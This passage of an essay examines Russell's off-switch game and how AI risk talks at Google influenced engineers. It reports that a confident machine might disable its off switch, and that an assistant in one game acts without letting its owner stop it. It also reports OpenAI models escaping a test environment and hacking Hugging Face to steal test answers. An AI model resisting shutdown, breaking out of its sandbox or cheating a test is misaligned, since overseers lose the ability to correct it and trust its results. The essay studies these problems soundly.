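Soares's colleagues at MIRI worried about the bottom of the table above. As a machine learns more about its owner, it becomes more confident and has less reason to defer. It might foresee this, disable the switch now, learn whatever it still needs to, and then act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this gap in 2016. They noted that the robot in their game can learn about $u$ only from the owner's use of the switch, and that a robot with other sources might bypass the switch.

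If the machine has learned the right preferences, this is fairly harmless, since it would resist being switched off only when the owner was making a mistake. The danger is that it learns the wrong ones. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that printed an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, illustrates this with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. The machine has a reason to find out the color, but once it knows, it has no reason to let anyone stop it.

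Russell answered that such a machine would have to start out giving zero probability to every normal human preference, which no sensible designer would allow. He said that if what it learned was only slightly wrong, and people got 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would still probably be far better off than without it. He also said that a machine could defend a period of learning without an off switch only if it was sure that people wouldn't object, in which case the learning was probably harmless. Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He thought that any learning rule anyone knew how to write would settle on preferences far from human ones.

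Russell is right that the paperclip machine is contrived, but his 99.9% figure depends on a small error in the preferences causing only a small loss. Soares, speaking at Google, quoted an observation of Russell's that gives a reason to doubt this: when an objective leaves out some variables, an optimizer will often push them to extreme values. Leaving out one thing that people care about could therefore cause a loss far greater than 0.1%. The off-switch result protects people while the machine is uncertain about their preferences, but it offers little protection once a faulty method has made the machine confident, which is when people would most need the switch.

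MIRI also objected that nobody knew how to put this kind of uncertainty into modern AI. Russell said this was true only of deep learning, and that future systems might combine it with methods that are easier to program. The leading systems of 2026 still rely heavily on deep learning, so the objection is as strong as it was then.

### Several people, and a machine that knows more

The off-switch game assumes one owner. If the papers belong to a couple and only one of them wants to keep the tax records, the game doesn't specify who should hold the switch. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that one machine serving one person was the relatively easy case. With many people, designers would need to draw on economics and moral philosophy, which have long studied how to act for people whose wishes conflict.

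Russell discussed the book with political scientists on September 10, 2020, a date given in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell’s Recent Media Appearances* (2020). According to *Stuart Russell Human Compatible AI Roundtable*, three critics responded at the American Political Science Association's annual meeting: Allan Dafoe, who directed a center on AI governance at Oxford; Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Russell answered that machines should consult people and revise their objectives accordingly. This leaves open whom machines should consult and what they should do when people's answers conflict.

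The game also assumes that the owner knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, another paper with Russell as a co-author, dropped this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code to delete files on a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was made for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

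| | Code for old system | Code for new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with the old system has to say no, because the code is as likely to crash the computer as to work. A person with the new system says yes, so the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it asks only about new-system code and runs old-system code, which at worst fails harmlessly, without asking. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best plan here sometimes has the assistant act without giving the person a chance to stop it, even though the person is perfectly rational and the assistant has exactly the same goals as the person.

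The assistant could avoid this by telling the person which code it has. It could then always ask, and the average payoff would rise to 2. But a machine that knows far more than people may be unable to explain everything relevant. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which a partial remedy, either giving the person more information or allowing limited communication, made the machine defer less often.

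### Company rules in 2026

By 2026 AI companies were writing their own rules on human intent and shutdown. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes faithfulness to human intent the basis for how its models should behave. The models should serve what people value, and OpenAI treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of that. This resembles Russell's view that a request is evidence of a person's wider preferences, though OpenAI may not have got the idea from him. OpenAI also sets firm boundaries and keeps its models subject to human oversight, so a model's duty to accept oversight doesn't depend on how uncertain it is about what people want.

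Microsoft's draft code is stricter about shutdown. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Russell's robot accepts shutdown because it expects the owner to know better. A model that followed Microsoft's draft would accept shutdown even when it was sure the owner was wrong. If such a rule also required the file-deleting assistant to ask every time, the average payoff would fall from 1.75 to 1. But people could still switch off a machine that was confidently mistaken, if training could make it follow the rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

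## What is known about the talks' influence on technology workers

By 2026 AI companies were writing rules for problems that Bostrom, Soares and Russell had described years earlier. The talks could have contributed to this only if people who build AI heard them and thought or worked differently as a result. Nearly everyone at Google could have heard Bostrom, but there is hardly any record of who did. No first-hand account has turned up from an engineer whose thinking or work changed because of one of the talks.

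### The audience

No attendance figure or dated view count has turned up for Bostrom's lecture. The average Talks at Google video had about 55,000 views in 2025, but the lecture's own figure could be much higher or lower. Even an exact view count would not show how many Google employees saw the lecture, because YouTube does not show which viewers work at Google and does not count employees who watched in the room or on an internal copy.

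TED probably reached a much larger public. A copy of the web page for Russell's 2017 TED talk shows 1,465,832 views, about 27 times the Talks at Google average. The copy is undated, so the ratio is rough, but somebody who learned of Russell's ideas from a video may well have watched the TED talk. A lecture at Google had the advantage that most of the people in the room worked for a company building AI.

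The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) lists an earlier Bostrom talk at a Google event, Google@Thought in Brussels, in March 2014, six months before the Mountain View lecture. The listing gives no title, so the talk may not have been about AI. The names of past guests are a poor guide to how often speakers discussed AI risk. The physicist Max Tegmark, for example, became a prominent voice on AI risk, but he visited Google's office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to discuss *Our Mathematical Universe*, a book about the nature of reality.

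### Other routes to the same ideas

Engineers in 2014 could also come across Bostrom's argument outside Google's lecture series. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's schedule, he was due at Microsoft Research and at a sold-out event in Seattle two days before the Google lecture. The day after the lecture, he was due at MIRI in Berkeley.

The book reached far more people than the tour did. Khatchadourian reports that it became a Times best-seller and that Elon Musk promoted it on Twitter, warning that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates also recommended it. Some of the Google employees at the lecture had probably already heard of the book and went because it interested them, so the lecture may have contributed little to any worries they had about AI afterwards.

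Others were organizing to read Bostrom's book before he spoke at Google. An online group announced its plans on August 31, 2014, and began weekly discussions in mid-September. In the comments on its first session, *Superintelligence Reading Group*, one commenter asked whether it was dangerous for a company with Google's store of human knowledge to pursue artificial general intelligence. Another thought Google was still a long way from achieving this, but wanted serious regulation of such efforts.

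Soares had worked at Microsoft and Google before entering the field, according to the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), so his 2017 talk was a return to a former employer. By October 2025 he had worked on AI risk for more than a decade, so he had changed careers by 2015, but it isn't clear from this whether he left Google before Bostrom's visit. If he did, the ideas had reached at least one employee by some means other than Bostrom's talk.

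In January 2015 Tegmark hosted a closed-door conference in Puerto Rico, where Bostrom joined AI researchers, legal scholars and people working on AI safety. The conference led to an open letter calling for more work to make AI "robust and beneficial", which many prominent researchers signed. Musk pledged $10 million in grants for AI safety, and academics applied for the money. A researcher deciding whether to work on safety probably gave more weight to respected colleagues' signatures and a possible grant than to a guest lecture.

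Progress in AI may have mattered even more. Some years before the Puerto Rico meeting, the Microsoft scientist Eric Horvitz had gathered AI researchers at Asilomar in California to discuss the field's long-term consequences, including Good's intelligence explosion. Most were skeptical. Bart Selman, who helped organize the discussion, recalled the attitude as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". Deep learning then improved so quickly that by 2015 Google's network made slightly fewer errors than people on a standard test of identifying photographs, 4.8% against 5%. Researchers in Puerto Rico took the long-term questions more seriously, although the basic argument had hardly changed since Asilomar. Bostrom's book also appeared between the two meetings, so the change can't be attributed to progress in AI alone.

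### Accounts and surveys

The best-documented listeners at Google are poor examples for judging the talks' influence. Kurzweil had already been writing about superhuman machines for years, and Hinton kept working on AI although he considered the problem hopeless. Hinton's case shows why people's beliefs about AI should be considered separately from what they do about it.

Surveys that asked people in AI safety what brought them to the field could give a more general answer. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* used data from three organizations to examine how AI researchers' experience and exposure to arguments about AI affected their responses to AI safety. A commenter on the analysis described a more relevant survey, which asked 70 people about their attitudes to arguments for AI risk, or "what converted you". The commenter offered to share the results privately,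 so it is unclear whether anyone named a talk at Google.

Even the full results might not help much, because 70 people is a small sample for finding a rare influence. If one person in a hundred had entered the field because of Bostrom's lecture, the chance that none of them would appear in a random sample of 70 is

$$0.99^{70} \approx 0.49.$$

The survey would miss them about half the time. Questioning the audience just before and after a talk, then again a year later, would work better. The same commenter's group had surveyed attitudes before and after its own AI safety events, but no such survey of a Google talk has been found.

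*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts still had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety, more than ten years after Bostrom's tour, and that those who knew least about them worried least about catastrophe. This may be because explaining the ideas makes people more concerned, or because people who are already worried read more about the subject. In the second case, another lecture might change little.

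The survey also describes earlier research on persuasion, in which machine learning researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field to more philosophical material. Soares's broom example and Russell's off-switch game should therefore have suited Google's engineers better than Bostrom's talk about his book.

A member of the online reading group praised Bostrom's fable about the sparrows and the owl as a very clean introduction to AI risk, then asked some acquaintances to read it. Even with the book's title as a hint, most missed the point, and they were more likely to think the story was about the futility of trying to control nature. The test was small and informal, but the member had expected most of them to understand the fable, and a speaker at Google could easily have made the same mistake about an audience.

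### What Google's researchers did later

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper describes practical problems such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or one that earns its reward without doing the work. The vase example resembles Soares's flooded workshop, but Soares's talk appeared the following year, so it can't have inspired the paper.

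Bostrom's lecture came before the paper, but the paper said that people could discuss AI accidents without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that such scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. The researchers clearly knew the kind of argument Bostrom was making, but they could have learned it from the book, the press or one another, and they chose to present the problem differently.

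Ten years later, Amodei and Olah, who had by then co-founded Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on July 28, 2026. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They don't ask any company to slow down now.

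akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the public list made that day, has 1,134 signatories, 191 of them from Google. By August 2 the total was 1,324, the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. Andrew Trask compared signatures on the evening of July 28 with the number of employees on LinkedIn, in figures that appear in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026):

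| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |

The percentage for Google is probably too high. The count of 10,219 employees seems to cover only DeepMind, but the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. They would be a much smaller share of Google's whole workforce.

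Google has the lowest share, and Anthropic, which did not exist when any of the talks took place, has the highest. One might expect Google's share to be the highest if the talks had been a major cause of concern, but this is only weak evidence against their influence. Worried engineers may have moved from Google to Anthropic, as Amodei and Olah did by way of OpenAI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits helped organize the letter, so the shares may partly reflect whom the organizers could reach.

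None of the 70 people who left public comments with their signatures mentioned Bostrom, Soares, Russell or a talk. Several mentioned what they had seen at work. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years evaluating what AI could do and still found the recent pace of progress shocking. Alex Cloud of Anthropic had been writing code himself a year earlier, but now gave high-level instructions to Claude, which ran the experiments. Walker Smith of Meta cited an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI had revealed this only a week before the letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

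The petition comments are short, so someone might leave out a lecture that first drew their attention to the subject years before. Some of the comments contain the speakers' ideas. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a race toward an "intelligence explosion", and Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote that AI has no off switch that people can just flip. But both ideas are much older than the talks. The first came from Good, and Russell quotes Alan Turing in his TED talk discussing in 1951 whether people could control machines by turning off the power.

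Bostrom's lecture came nearly 12 years before the letter, but that order is very little evidence of the lecture's effect. If, for example, 20 of Google's 191 signatories had watched it, that would suggest an effect only if colleagues in similar jobs who hadn't watched it were less likely to sign. Even then, the 20 might have watched because they were already worried. Nobody has published data comparing how often viewers and non-viewers signed, or a way to rule out that earlier worry explains the difference.

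It is clearer how Russell's ideas reached Google. Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and signed the letter, co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game* with Russell. She knew the argument from working on it, and would have brought it to Google even if Russell had never spoken there.

### Attention to present harms

Some critics thought any influence the speakers had was harmful because it drew attention away from problems AI was already causing. Khatchadourian found that many prominent researchers in 2015 considered Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction from AI's near-term benefits and moral dilemmas. AI at the time could barely guide a robot through opening a door, and one researcher compared the fear of it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, called the debate "really about religion". Khatchadourian thought Bostrom's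 book had helped polarize the debate, making it harder for researchers to take a middle position.

Most researchers who had begun to think about the ethics of AI were working on more immediate problems, such as privacy, unemployment and driverless cars. Bostrom feared that this work would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term", though he allowed that it might be useful to build connections between these researchers and those focused on the longer term.

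Both worries depend on the assumption that any attention one group gains is lost to the other. That may be true of research grants and newspaper space, so the critics had a reasonable case against the publicity around the book. Their case is much less convincing against one lecture among the many that Google hosted.

At least some signers of the 2026 letter worried about both kinds of harm. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, Mathieu Lariviere of Meta listed discrimination and privacy violations alongside the loss of human control over advanced AI. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation because of risks to safety, jobs, democratic institutions and the environment.
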